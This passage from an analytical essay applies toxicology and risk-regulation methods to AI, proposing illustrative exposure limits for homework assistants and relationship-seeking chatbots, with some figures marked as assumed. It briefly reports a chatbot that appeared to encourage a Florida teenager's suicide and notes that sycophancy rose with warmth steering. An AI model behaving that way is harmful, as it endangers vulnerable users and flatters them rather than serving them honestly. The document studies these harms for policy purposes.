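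To do the same for AI, researchers would need harmless doses for hundreds of products, sorted by features that predict harm, and they don't have even one. A regulator could still exempt very brief contact, such as ordering pizza through a chatbot, but the exemption would be based on common sense rather than a calculation.

Assessors who use the margin of exposure (the starting value divided by actual exposure) have to decide how large it should be. For chemicals that cause cancer by damaging genes, European assessors consider a margin of 10,000 or more to be of low concern. That figure multiplies the usual factor of 100 by another 100, to allow for differences in how people repair their DNA and because the starting value is itself a harmful dose. The margins calculated earlier for two students were only 2 and 12. No margin based on hours could come near 10,000, so no chatbot could qualify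 as low concern under this standard.

The last default bases the threshold on the distribution of exposure in the population, not on harm. Scientists know of no safe level of lead in children's blood, so since 2012 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention has used as its threshold the level that 97.5% of children aged one to five fall below. This was initially 5 micrograms per decilitre and has been 3.5 since 2021. A child above it has more lead than almost all other children, which gives a doctor reason to look for the source.

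Regularly updating a percentile-based reference value works for lead because exposure has been falling. American children averaged about 15 micrograms per deciliter of blood in the late 1970s and now average less than 1, so each update makes the standard stricter. Chatbot use is rising, so a reference value set at the 97.5th percentile of students' use of AI to draft essays would rise too. A level of use that exceeded the value in 2026 might fall below it in 2029. An evaluator could avoid this by fixing the value based on one early year's distribution.

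### Weak and strong precaution

All these defaults favour safety to some degree when evidence is missing. The precautionary principle is the general argument for doing so, but its versions differ widely in what they require. The 1992 Rio Declaration contains the weak version, under which governments should not use scientific uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures where damage may be serious or irreversible. This rules out one excuse for delay but doesn't require any particular action.

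Strong versions of the precautionary principle require action and shift the burden of proof. The Wingspread Statement, which a group of scientists and activists issued in 1998, calls for precautions whenever an activity threatens health or the environment, even if nobody has fully established cause and effect. It places the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. On the strictest reading, a company could not offer a homework assistant to children until it had shown that years of use do no harm, and proving that would require a trial that nobody can run.

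The European Commission set out a middle position in 2000. It reserved the principle for cases in which a scientific evaluation has identified a possible danger but cannot determine the risk with enough certainty, and it attached six conditions. Suppose a regulator requires homework assistants for under-16s to offer hints before finished text, for two years. The conditions would apply as follows:

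- Proportionality: the rule restricts one behaviour and leaves the assistant available.
- Non-discrimination: it covers every company's assistant, including general chatbots in a homework mode.
- Consistency: it treats chatbots like other services that supply finished answers, such as homework websites.
- Costs and benefits: the regulator compares acting with not acting, including the cost to students who need more than hints.
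- Review: the rule lapses after two years unless new evidence supports it.
- Responsibility for evidence: companies have to supply data on unaided performance, since they control the product.

The Turkish trial, in which the ordinary chatbot lowered exam scores and the hint-giving one did not, gives this rule reasonable support. A ban on all chatbot use for homework would be much harder to justify under the first and fourth conditions.

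### The case for acting early

Evidence of slow harm tends to arrive after everyone has been exposed. *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* describes how, around 1961, toxicologists at DuPont linked low doses of PFAS, a group of long-lasting synthetic chemicals, to enlarged livers in rats. The company suppressed the evidence, and public research took decades to catch up. By then PFAS were in drinking water and in people's blood. AI companies likewise hold the best data on their own products, and a regulator who waits for proof gives them little reason to share it.

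Waiting to set a limit also makes harm harder to study, because researchers lose their comparison group as the last children who don't use AI start using it. And when students habituate, a limit introduced in their third year comes after most of the damage.

The weakness of this argument is that people could have made it about almost any new technology, including calculators. It needs to start from some positive evidence of harm, which is why the Commission's requirement of an identified danger matters. The trials of unaided performance meet that requirement for deskilling, but the surveys barely meet it for depression.

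### The case against, and some replies

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) that the strong version of the precautionary principle forbids every option, including doing nothing. Keeping a drug off the market protects patients from side effects but lets others die of the disease. People think the principle gives clear advice because they notice some risks and overlook others, especially the loss of benefits they have never had.

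The objection is serious for AI. A student whose parents can't help with algebra may have no tutor in the evening except a chatbot. If a precautionary rule takes the chatbot away, her lower marks will look like an ordinary student's difficulties, and nobody will blame the regulator. That harm is also slow and spread thinly across many students, so anyone who counts the harms of AI carefully should count the harms of restricting it just as carefully.

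Radiation policy offers a real dispute of this kind. The NRC argues that ALARA, as practised, may do society more harm than the radiation it prevents, because it discourages nuclear power. Yet in its own draft analysis, the NRC estimates that the proposed rule would save industry about $9.5 million a year, which is small for such a large industry. The NRC says that some benefits cannot be calculated, but these would have to be much larger than the ones it did calculate to support its argument.

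Defenders of precaution can reply that Sunstein is criticizing the strong version. He accepts weak versions as sensible, and he favours special caution about catastrophes. The Commission's conditions already require regulators to consider the drawbacks of acting. A narrow rule can also keep most of the benefit, as the hints-first rule does for most students.

Critics can object that provisional rules tend to become permanent, and that even narrow rules hurt some people, such as a student with dyslexia who needs a full draft to work from. How far a precaution should go therefore depends on how much of a burden it imposes and whether the harm is reversible. A change to a children's product is easy to defend on weak evidence if it imposes little burden and the loss it aims to prevent may be permanent. A cap on adults' hours of use is harder to defend on such evidence if they can stop whenever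 they choose and the harm may fade once they do.

### The Delaney Clause

The choice of default can settle a case before anyone examines the evidence, so people fight over it. In 1958 Congress passed the Delaney Clause, which forbids any food additive that causes cancer in people or animals at any dose. *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* explains that critics thought the rats in studies of artificial sweeteners had received unrealistic doses. Public health advocates answered that better methods were revealing harms that had always existed. When the FDA moved to ban saccharin in 1977, Congress blocked the ban and required a warning label until 2000. In January 2025 the FDA cited the clause when it revoked its authorization of a red food dye that causes cancer in male rats, by a mechanism that the agency said does not occur in humans.

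Doe, Boobis and colleagues (2021) argue in *The codification of hazard and its impact on the hazard versus risk controversy* that yes-or-no rules make sense only if no harmless level can be found or if all the chemicals are equally dangerous. The dose that causes tumours in animals varies between carcinogens by a factor of up to a billion. One of the paper's ten authors worked for the pesticide company Syngenta and several were consultants, but the billionfold range comes from official European guidance.

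A zero-tolerance rule also becomes stricter whenever measurement improves. An AI company that randomized a feature among 20 million users could detect a change of about a thousandth of a standard deviation. If the rule prohibited any detectable harm to unaided skill, almost every feature would probably fail, including spelling correction. When data are limited, Doe and colleagues prefer three to five bands of severity and potency. An evaluator could place spelling correction, hints and finished essays in different bands, with progressively stricter duties, long before she had enough data to fit a curve.

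### Radiation, 2025 to 2026

In May 2025, as part of a plan to expand nuclear power, President Trump ordered the NRC to reconsider the linear no-threshold model and ALARA. He also ordered it to consider "determinate" limits, meaning fixed doses below which nobody would have to take further precautions. The law firm Pillsbury notes that the Department of Energy dropped ALARA in January 2026 without a direct replacement.

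In July, the NRC responded by keeping the model but dropping the ALARA duty. It found no scientific basis for a cancer threshold and no alternative model ready for use. It cited a 2020 analysis which concluded that a threshold, if one exists, is no higher than 1 rem; the limit for workers is 5 rem a year. The NRC called ALARA subjective and said that operators often apply it without a reasonable stopping point. In place of ALARA, it proposed fixed dose levels below the limit, each of which would trigger further protective measures.

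*As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule* (McDermott, 2026) reports that the main dose limits would not change and that the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, described the plan as "removing the ambiguity". However, AIP notes that the NRC could allow higher limits case by case. The change was still in preparation in late August, according to *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* (Brumfiel, 2026), and in October *The Trump Administration's Pro-Cancer Agenda* (2026), a report by the campaign group NRDC, still called it a proposal.

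The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Proposes to Weaken Radiation Protections, Putting Workers and Communities at Risk* points out that the NRC confirmed the science while removing the duty based on it. The objection is partly right. On the linear model, a worker's added risk of fatal cancer is about 1 in 400 from receiving 5 rem in a year and 1 in 20,000 from receiving 0.1 rem. Both doses comply with the limit, so workers' protection depends heavily on how strict the new trigger levels are in practice. But the NRC is also right that a duty without a stopping point gives operators little guidance. An AI rule modelled on ALARA should therefore state from the start how much cost or lost usefulness would justify not reducing risk further.

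### The dispute over IRIS

Since 1985, EPA's Integrated Risk Information System (IRIS) has published toxicity values for chemicals, including the methylmercury limit. Regulators across the United States use them. In February 2026, Bloomberg Government's *Industry Group Seeks to End Use of Certain EPA Toxicity Values* (2026) reported that the American Chemistry Council, which represents manufacturers, wanted the programme eliminated. Two months later, Fotouhi told EPA's regulatory offices to make their own assessments and to review past decisions that relied on IRIS. Existing values remain public, with a disclaimer that EPA does not necessarily intend them as regulatory levels.

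Fotouhi reasons that choosing an uncertainty factor, a curve or a benchmark response is partly a policy judgment, so the office that administers the law should make it. The choice is partly a policy judgment, as the Red Book also said, but the Red Book recommended that agencies follow uniform guidelines when they fill gaps in the evidence. Goldhaber warns in *Adios, IRIS* that separate offices may bring back the inconsistency that IRIS was meant to prevent. An office that wants a lenient rule could also choose lenient factors.

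Scientists told ProPublica that the review could reopen even old standards, such as those for arsenic in drinking water and lead in paint. NRDC says EPA moved away from assuming "no safe level" when it reassessed formaldehyde. It expects EPA to do the same for other carcinogens. NRDC is campaigning against these changes, and its predictions may be wrong. Still, the formaldehyde case shows how changing a default can loosen a limit without any new finding that the chemical is safer.

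No public body has yet chosen the defaults for AI, so in practice companies choose them whenever they treat a lack of evidence as a reason to keep a feature. An evaluator could reduce later disputes by publishing her safety factors before seeing the results, along with the reason for each factor and the study that would justify lowering it.

### Where the comparison with chemicals fails

Toxicologists often split the safety factor for differences between people into two parts of about 3, one for how much of a chemical reaches the vulnerable tissue and one for how strongly the tissue reacts. The same split can partly account for a chatbot that adapts to its user. A struggling student may receive three times as many finished answers per hour as the average student, because she asks for them and the chatbot remembers that she likes them, and she may lose three times as much from each. Her loss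 per hour would then be nine times the average. The two parts often have separate causes with chemicals, but the same weakness can cause both with a chatbot, so an evaluator should measure the answers a student receives as well as her hours.

New versions weaken the comparison with chemicals even more, because they can make a chatbot study out of date before it is published. A limit on behaviour, such as the share of requests that produce a finished essay, stays useful longer than a cap on hours of use because a company can retest each version against it. A company can also withdraw a harmful feature in a day, which is impossible with PFAS in the water supply, but the skills that students lost in the meantime may take longer to return.

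Because chatbots bring benefits, limits on their use should be set more like those for nutrients than those for pollutants. People need zinc, but too much of it interferes with their use of copper. In 2001 the US Institute of Medicine took 60 milligrams a day as the lowest harmful dose for adults and divided it by only 1.5, which gave an upper limit of 40. A factor of 10 would have given 6 milligrams, less than the 8 that women need and the 11 that men need. An evaluator of homework assistants should estimate the amount of use that helps students most, which nobody has measured so far, and reject any safety factor that pushes the limit below it.

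*What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* acknowledges that limits on systems that produce text affect free expression in a way that limits on industrial chemicals do not. In the United States, protections for speech can reverse the precautionary burden of proof. When California restricted the sale of violent video games to minors, it relied on studies that linked the games to aggression. The Supreme Court struck the law down in 2011, finding that the studies showed correlation at best. It held that the state bore the risk of uncertainty, so ambiguous proof was not enough.

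Courts have not settled whether a chatbot's replies count as protected speech. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined to treat them as speech at an early stage of a lawsuit against Character.AI. If other courts decide that they are protected speech, a law requiring assistants to give hints before answers could need stronger evidence than any study yet provides, because it dictates what the assistant says. A school that buys an assistant set to give hints first would probably avoid the problem.

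## Deciding how much harm is acceptable

If a perfect study found that 2% of students who draft with a chatbot for four hours a week lose the ability to write an essay unaided, people would still have to decide whether 2% is too many. A parent and a company could accept every figure in the study and still want different limits, because they disagree about how much a lost skill matters, what the chatbot's help is worth and who should bear the risk.

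### Five rules, five limits

Suppose that each weekly hour of drafting adds half a percentage point to an ordinary student's risk of losing the skill over three years. One student in ten is more sensitive, and her risk rises by two points an hour. A regulator values each lost skill at $20,000, and the first hours of help are worth the most. If students use their full allowance, these invented figures give:

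| Weekly cap | Ordinary students harmed | Sensitive students harmed | Value of the help per student | Cost of the harm per student | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ½ hour | 0.25% | 1% | $220 | $65 | $155 |
| 2 hours | 1% | 4% | $700 | $260 | $440 |
| 4 hours | 2% | 8% | $1,100 | $520 | $580 |
| 6 hours | 3% | 12% | $1,300 | $780 | $520 |
| 8 hours | 4% | 16% | $1,400 | $1,040 | $360 |

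One rule is a fixed maximum risk per person. If the maximum is 1% for an ordinary student, the cap is 2 hours. Britain's Health and Safety Executive sets a maximum yearly risk of death of 1 in 1,000 for workers and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public exposed to the risk by others. Lost skills have no established maximum, so a regulator would have to invent one.

Balancing costs and benefits gives a cap of 4 hours, where the net benefit is greatest. But that result depends on valuing a lost skill at $20,000. If the regulator valued it at $10,000, the best cap in the table would be 6 hours. The method also lets small gains for many students outweigh large losses for a few, and at 4 hours, 8% of the sensitive students come to harm.

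A regulator could instead protect the most sensitive group. The US Clean Air Act does roughly this. It requires EPA to set its main air quality standards to protect groups such as people with asthma, and it bars EPA from considering the cost. Applying the 1% maximum to sensitive students gives a cap of half an hour, which deprives everyone else of most of the help. A separate cap for sensitive students would avoid this, but only if schools could identify them before they were harmed.

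The fourth rule is to compare the risk with risks that people already tolerate. If schools accept a 3% risk of the same harm from homework websites, a cap of 6 hours would be consistent with that. However, schools may tolerate the websites only because nobody has measured the damage, and a student who uses both the websites and the AI bears both risks.

The last rule, consent, sets no cap. The company tells users about the risk and they choose for themselves. This is reasonable for an adult who can easily stop, but much less so for a 14-year-old whose teacher expects her to use the chatbot. Informed consent also requires people to notice what is happening to them, and the Turkish students who lost 17% on their maths exam did not notice the loss.

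The same data thus support a cap of half an hour, 2, 4 or 6 hours, or no cap, depending on the rule. Regulators can also combine rules. For example, they could reject any cap under which more than 5% of sensitive students are harmed, which leaves caps of up to 2.5 hours, and then choose the remaining cap with the greatest net benefit.

### Small shifts in large populations

In *Sick Individuals and Sick Populations* (1985), the British epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose pointed out that many people at low risk can produce more cases of a disease than a few people at high risk. One of his examples was Down's syndrome. Mothers under 30 had the lowest risk of having an affected baby, but they had so many babies that they accounted for about half the cases. Mothers aged 40 or over accounted for 13%.

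The same arithmetic applies to a small change in everyone. Suppose loneliness scores follow a bell curve and 10% of people are above a clinical cut-off, which is then 1.28 standard deviations above the average. If AI makes everyone lonelier by a tenth of a standard deviation, the cut-off is only 1.18 above the new average. The share of people beyond it becomes

1 − Φ(1.28 − 0.10) ≈ 11.9%

where Φ gives the share of a bell curve below a given point. In a population of ten million, about 187,000 more people would be above the cut-off. For rarer conditions the number is smaller, but the proportional increase is larger:

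| Share above the cut-off before | Share after the shift | Extra people per ten million | Proportional increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 28.3% | 328,000 | 13% |
| 10% | 11.9% | 187,000 | 19% |
| 5% | 6.1% | 112,000 | 22% |
| 1% | 1.3% | 30,000 | 30% |

A shift of this size is plausible, since in the trial by Zhao and colleagues, a two-week break from AI reduced regular users' loneliness by about as much.

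Each of the 187,000 people has become only slightly lonelier, moving from just below the cut-off to just above it, so counting them all as new illnesses would exaggerate the harm. The calculation also assumes that everyone shifts equally. If one person in ten became lonelier by a full standard deviation and nobody else changed, the average shift would be the same, but 12.9% of people would be above the cut-off. In that case, a regulator would do better to find and help that tenth than to restrict everyone.

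When the harm really is spread evenly, a limit on use benefits the population a great deal but each person very little, which Rose called the prevention paradox. A student who gives up two hours of help a week to avoid losing a tenth of a standard deviation may reasonably think the limit isn't worth it. Changing the assistant's default behavior would mean she gives up less.

### Road noise

Traffic noise bothers many people mildly, and no doctor could trace one patient's heart attack to the street outside. WHO Europe's *Environmental Noise Guidelines for the European Region* (2018) therefore had to state how much harm is too much. For each outcome, an expert panel chose the smallest increase it considered relevant, then read the noise level off a curve:

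| Outcome | Increase the panel chose | Road noise at which it occurs |
|---|---|---|
| New cases of heart disease | 5% more than without the noise | 59.3 dB |
| People highly annoyed | 10% of the population | 53.3 dB |
| People whose sleep is highly disturbed | 3% of the population | 45.4 dB at night |
| Children's reading | one month's delay | no estimate |

The first two levels are averages over 24 hours that count evening and night noise more heavily. The panel set the general limit at 53 dB, the level for annoyance, because it was the lower of the two. The annoyance curve came from studies of about 34,000 people. Night noise has a separate limit of 45 dB.

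The panel first considered 5% for sleep disturbance, but decided this would leave too many people affected. It chose 3% to match WHO's 2009 guidelines on night noise, and kept 10% for annoyance because annoyance is less serious. WHO rates the severity of a health problem from 0 to 1, with 0.02 for high annoyance and 0.07 for highly disturbed sleep. Multiplying each rating by the panel's limit gives 0.0020 for annoyance and 0.0021 for sleep. The two limits therefore allow almost the same total burden, although the panel does not mention this calculation.

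The threshold for heart disease was harder to set. In a country of 20 million people, a 5% increase would mean several thousand extra cases a year, so the panel considered 1% instead, but kept 5% after long discussion. In the panel's data, risk rises by 8% for every 10 dB above 53 dB, so a 1% increase would occur at about 54.3 dB. That is still above the level for annoyance, so choosing 5% over 1% did not affect the limit on road noise.

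WHO Europe warns that the limits may not fully protect vulnerable groups. The limits mark a level at which "effects certainly begin". Governments still have to weigh cost and feasibility before making them law.

The month's delay in reading is the closest of these benchmarks to deskilling. American ten-year-olds gain roughly 0.4 standard deviations in reading in a year, so a month's gain is about 0.03. EPA's benchmark for methylmercury was a loss of 0.36 standard deviations, more than ten times as large. But EPA then divided the dose by 10, and under its linear dose-response model the average loss at the final limit would be at most about 0.04. The two bodies used different methods for different hazards but ended up tolerating a similar loss. That may be a coincidence, but it gives an evaluator of homework assistants a reasonable starting figure.

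### Gambling

*Developing Lower-Risk Gambling Guidelines* (Young, Hodgins and colleagues, 2021) used 11 surveys of more than 60,000 people in eight countries to develop limits on gambling. The surveys recorded how often people gambled, how much they lost, and whether they had suffered harm, such as betting more than they could afford. The researchers plotted over 260 curves relating gambling to harm and looked for the limits that best separated harmed gamblers from unharmed ones.

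Choosing the best limit involves a value judgment. A low limit catches most of the harmed gamblers but also flags many who are fine, while a high limit flags fewer who are fine but misses more who are harmed. *The Development of Empirically Derived Australian Low-Risk Gambling Limits* explains that earlier studies gave the two errors equal weight because researchers had no rationale for favouring either. Equal weight can still produce many false alarms. If 50 of 1,000 gamblers are harmed, and a limit classifies 70% of each group correctly, it catches 35 harmed gamblers and wrongly flags 285 of the 950 unharmed ones. That may be acceptable for a limit suggested in a leaflet, but not for one used in a law that stops people gambling.

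The Canadian project used equal weights to find the lower end of each range. For the upper end, it chose the limit that gave the fewest false alarms while still identifying at least half of those harmed. The ranges were gambling on 5 to 8 days a month, spending 1% to 3% of household income, and playing 3 or 4 types of game. The final advice was to gamble on no more than 4 days a month, spend no more than 1% of household income before tax, and avoid regularly playing more than 2 types of game.

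Four days is outside the range that the curves produced, and nothing special happens to harm at that point:

| Days gambled per month | Report financial harm | Report relationship harm | Report emotional harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or fewer | 2.4% | 1.0% | 2.9% |
| 3–4 | 4.9% | 2.9% | 6.4% |
| 5–6 | 6.1% | 2.5% | 6.8% |
| 7–8 | 8.7% | 3.8% | 9.1% |
| 9 or more | 18.9% | 13.1% | 20.8% |

Young and colleagues chose a limit of four gambling days a month partly because people can remember it as once a week. They also surveyed 4,583 gamblers. Almost half called four days "just right", and almost 40% found six a little too high. They worried that gamblers would ignore a limit that seemed too strict.

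The data support the spending limit more strongly, because all four kinds of harm were about four times as common among people who spent 1% to 2% of their income as among those who spent almost nothing. But 5.6% of those just under the limit still reported financial harm, compared with 1.9% of the lowest spenders, so the guidelines are accurately called "lower-risk" rather than "safe."

The group left any benefits of gambling out of its decision because it found no conclusive evidence for them. An evaluator of chatbots would have to consider benefits, since trials have found that some AI tools improve learning.

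### Nicotine

Benowitz and Henningfield (1994), in *Establishing a Nicotine Threshold for Addiction*, looked for the amount of nicotine that cigarettes could contain without addicting young people. They began with "chippers", the roughly 10% of American smokers who regularly smoke five or fewer cigarettes a day and mostly have no withdrawal symptoms when they stop. Their argument runs as follows:

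1. Smoking five cigarettes a day produces about 70 nanograms of cotinine, a breakdown product of nicotine, per millilitre of blood. Addicted smokers average about 300. Benowitz and Henningfield put the cut-off at 50 to 70.
2. Multiplying cotinine by 0.08 gives the daily nicotine intake in milligrams. The cut-off corresponds to roughly 4 to 6 milligrams, so they proposed 5 as the threshold.
3. A young person might smoke up to 30 cigarettes a day, so each may deliver at most 5/30, or 0.17 milligrams.
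4. A determined smoker can absorb 40% of the nicotine in a cigarette. Dividing 0.17 by 0.4 gives a maximum content of 0.4 to 0.5 milligrams, compared with 8 or 9 in an ordinary cigarette.

They stressed that there is no sharp threshold and that researchers would have to test whether the limit prevented addiction. Chippers may also be unusually resistant to addiction, in which case their dose could still addict others. Partnership to End Addiction's *Smoking One to Four Cigarettes Daily Can Lead to Nicotine Addiction* reports on a later study of more than 6,700 smokers, in which almost two-thirds of those who smoked four or fewer a day were addicted to some degree. According to *Trends in Manufacturer-Reported Nicotine Yields in Cigarettes Sold in the United States*, the nicotine content might have to be as low as 0.05 milligrams to keep smokers from compensating by smoking more. In January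 2025, FDA's *Tobacco Product Standard for Nicotine Yield* still proposed a maximum close to the 1994 figure, at 0.7 milligrams per gram of tobacco, or roughly half a milligram per cigarette.

The third and fourth steps are the most useful for AI, because they turn a limit for each person into a limit on the product that works even for heavy users. Suppose students keep their writing skills if a chatbot writes no more than three drafts a week for them, and the heaviest users make 30 requests a week. The chatbot could then write a finished draft for at most one request in ten. A student could still get around this limit by using a second chatbot.

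It would be risky to infer a safe level of AI use from students who use chatbots lightly without becoming dependent. They don't show that the same use is safe for everyone, just as chippers, people who smoke lightly without becoming addicted, don't show that light smoking is safe for everyone.

### Time limits already in AI law

The Canadian group had data on more than 60,000 gamblers but declined to set a limit on session length because the evidence was too poor. Lawmakers have nevertheless chosen session length for companion chatbots.

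*CA SB243*, a California law enacted in 2025, includes some protections for users of any age, such as a required protocol for conversations about suicide. Its three-hour rule applies only to users the operator knows are minors. At least every three hours during a continuing conversation, the chatbot must remind them to take a break and remind them that it is not human, but they may continue the conversation.

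The three-hour interval was originally for repeating the disclosure that the chatbot is artificial, according to a summer 2025 analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. An earlier version, analysed by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, would have required the reminder for all users, along with reasonable steps against unpredictable rewards and other ways of encouraging more use. The final law kept the three-hour interval but dropped those steps, although they addressed the product's behaviour more directly.

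The Assembly committee cited individual cases in support of the bill, including a Florida teenager who died by suicide after a chatbot appeared to encourage him. Such cases are a strong reason to act on conversations about suicide, which the law also does, but they are not a reason to choose three hours over one or five. The law doesn't include a reason for that choice either.

China's rules have a broader aim. Singer and Sheehan (2026) of the Carnegie Endowment describe how the December 2025 draft targeted addiction and other psychological harms from companions and chatbots. Techdatorom, a technology site, reports that the draft required services to remind users that they were talking to AI at login, every two hours, or when they showed signs of overreliance. Services with a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users would also have needed a security assessment. Five government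 agencies published the final measures on 10 April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). The two-hour figure comes from the draft, so anyone who has to comply should check it against the final text.

The available research offers little support for either interval. Milton and colleagues found that session length did not distinguish young adults who felt dependent on chatbots from those who did not. In the four-week trial by Fang and colleagues, the participant who talked most averaged almost 28 minutes a day and would have needed more than six days to accumulate three hours. A reminder may help the rare user who talks all night, but it won't reach someone who opens the app forty times a day for five minutes at a time. The overreliance trigger in China's draft is better targeted,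 if companies can detect overreliance reliably.

A reminder to take a break is a small burden, so a government can reasonably require one on weak evidence. It should also find out whether the reminder works. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* notes that California's operators must report their crisis referrals each year, but those reports will not show whether anyone took a break. A company could randomly assign users to get reminders after 30 minutes, one hour or three hours, then compare how long they keep chatting and how well they sleep.

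### Who should decide

Developers know their products best and can act fastest, but they earn money from use, so they would gain from a lenient limit. Regulators answer to the public, but the recent disputes over radiation and IRIS show that a change of government can change the assumptions regulators use. Scientists can estimate how many people a limit would harm, but their training gives them no special authority to decide how many are acceptable.

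The noise and gambling projects each had a partial remedy. If the noise panel had to vote on a recommendation, members who had developed the evidence for it could not take part, and a decision needed the votes of two-thirds of the rest. In the Canadian gambling project, lottery companies and the Canadian Gaming Association sat on an advisory committee, while a separate group of scientists set the limits.

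The Canadian scientists also consulted the people exposed, who know better than anyone what they would give up under a limit. But exposure can affect their judgment. Gamblers with problems were more likely than others to consider a limit of six days a month about right. Students who already depend on a chatbot might prefer a lenient cap, and children who have not yet used one cannot know what limit they would later want.

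Peter Sandman, a risk communication expert, thinks that specialists also misunderstand what the public means by risk. *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* recounts his definition of risk as hazard plus outrage. Hazard is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. Outrage is the public's reaction, which depends partly on whether people chose the risk and whether they trust those who control it. Experts focus on the hazard and ignore the outrage, while the public does the reverse. Sandman supports quantitative assessment but argues that officials who use it to dismiss the public will increase the outrage and eventually discredit the assessment.

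He is right that outrage often contains information that a hazard estimate leaves out. A parent who is angry that a company tested a companion chatbot on her son without asking is objecting to the lack of consent, and a lower estimate of the harm would not answer that objection. Outrage can also be part of the measured harm. WHO Europe notes that factors other than sound may explain up to a third of the variation in noise annoyance, and it lists a belief that the authorities have behaved badly as one of them.

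But outrage is a poor guide to slow harms, because people are rarely angry about a loss they have not noticed, and deskilling is easy to miss. Companion chatbots for children provoke far more anger than homework assistants, although the trials provide stronger evidence that homework assistants do harm. Public anger should therefore influence which questions regulators investigate and how much risk they allow when people have not chosen it, but not the estimate of the effect.

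For a homework assistant, scientists could publish a table like the one at the start of this section, with real figures and their uncertainty. A public body could then hear from students, parents and teachers, including those whom a strict cap would hurt, and choose a row. The company would supply data but have no vote. The body should publish its reasons along with the threshold, so that critics can tell whether they dispute the evidence or the value placed on a lost skill.

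## Two provisional AI limits worked through, with rules for revising them

Both limits calculated here are illustrations and are not ready to be adopted as they stand. One covers lost mathematics skill, and the other covers chatbots that try to form a relationship with the user. Numbers marked "assumed" are guesses or value judgments. The rest come from published studies or follow from the arithmetic.

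### Lost mathematics skill

Rismanchian and colleagues found that after ChatGPT's release, the log-odds of a correct answer to a word problem in supervised tests fell by 0.026 per quarter relative to graph problems. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. Suppose students answered 60% of word problems correctly before the release (assumed), and colleges will accept a fall of at most two percentage points (assumed). The time it takes to reach that line is

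[ln(0.60/0.40) − ln(0.58/0.42)] / 0.026 = 0.083 / 0.026 ≈ 3.2 quarters

On this estimate, students crossed the line around autumn 2023. The date is very uncertain, and it also depends on how large a fall is acceptable:

| Largest acceptable fall (assumed) | Best estimate | Pessimistic end of the 95% interval | Optimistic end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 1.6 quarters | 0.8 | 23 |
| 2 points | 3.2 quarters | 1.6 | 45 |
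| 5 points | 7.9 quarters | 3.9 | 111 |

These figures assume the loss grew steadily. If it was a sudden drop, students crossed the two-point line at once, and if it followed an S-shaped curve, they crossed it after 3.9 quarters. The data fit all three patterns about equally well.

The 3.2 and 1.6 quarters are lengths of time since ChatGPT's release. They resemble a benchmark dose and its lower bound, but no rule can cap elapsed time. By autumn 2023, a student who had never opened a chatbot had received the same "dose" as one who pasted in every problem. To convert the quarters into hours of use, an evaluator would need to know how much students were using chatbots by then, which the study did not observe. Assuming an average of half an hour a week, a two-point fall is a loss of four points per weekly hour, but assuming four hours a week, it is only half a point. A cap on hours based on the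 first figure would be eight times as strict as one based on the second.

The data can support a limit based on how well students answer without help some time after practising, which is what the study measured. Such a limit might require colleges and developers to act if supervised scores on word problems fall more than two points relative to scores on comparison problems. The estimated fall over eleven quarters, from 60% to 53%, is more than three times the limit. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve, there is about a 93% chance that the true fall exceeded two points. But that figure assumes that graph problems are a fair comparison, and poor reading after the pandemic could also have lowered scores on word problems.

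A limit on an outcome doesn't determine who must do what, because the use of any company's chatbot could lower scores. The response therefore has to be agreed in advance. Rismanchian and colleagues doubt that supervising every test is practical or fair, since the cost would fall hardest on poorly funded institutions. They prefer setting more problems that students cannot easily hand to a chatbot. A regulator could also require homework assistants to give hints before answers, a measure the Turkish classroom trial supports.

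### Relationship-seeking behaviour

In the steering-vector trial, Kirk and colleagues randomized the chatbot's warmth itself, so their results can support a limit on the product. They measured separation distress, one sign of attachment, on a scale from 0 to 100. The following curve is assumed, but it reproduces two of their findings, a peak at a strength of 0.5 and a gap of about 6 points between the warm and cold models:

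change in distress = 7s − 4s² − 4s³

Here s is the steering strength, and the change is relative to the unsteered model at s = 0.

| Strength | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in distress | −7 | −4 | 0 | +1.0 | +1.6 | +2.0 | +1.0 | −1 |

If we assume a benchmark response of a one-point rise, the starting value is 0.16. The median model released in 2025 was at 0.28 (interval 0.22 to 0.39), so it would exceed the limit. Lowering its value to 0.16 would reduce distress by only about 0.6 points out of 100, which is a weak case for a law. A three-point benchmark would give no limit, because the curve never rises that far.

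The curve falls back to one point at 0.8. A cap there would protect nobody from attachment, because models at 0.28 or 0.5 would already comply, and a company with a model at 1 would reduce its warmth to 0.8, raising its users' distress by two points. Even the cap of 0.16 would raise distress among users of a model at 1, so its overall benefit depends on how many products are beyond the peak. A high cap could still limit other effects of warmth. In the trial, belief that AI is actually conscious rose in a straight line with steering strength, and sycophancy also kept rising.

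More products may soon be beyond the peak. Kirk and colleagues tested 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that relationship-seeking rose by 0.95 points a year on a ten-point scale. One unit of steering strength adds about 2.4 points on a similar scale, so the trend is roughly 0.4 units a year. If the trend continued, the median model would move from 0.28 units to the peak in about seven months. After that, an evaluator who tracked only distress would see it fall and might credit the cap for the decline.

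The starting value is also imprecise. With about 400 people at each setting, a direct comparison of two settings has a margin of error of roughly four points. The rise from 0 to 0.5 could therefore be six points instead of two, or there could be no rise. If the rise were six points and the curve kept its shape, the starting value would drop from 0.16 to 0.05.

Safety margins make the limit still less certain, because zero on this scale is the unsteered model's ordinary behaviour and not an absence of exposure. An evaluator could divide the strength itself by an uncertainty factor, or divide its distance from the coldest model in the trial:

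| Uncertainty factor (assumed) | Limit after dividing the strength | Limit after dividing the distance from −1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 0.08 | −0.42 |
| 3 | 0.05 | −0.61 |
| 10 | 0.02 | −0.88 |

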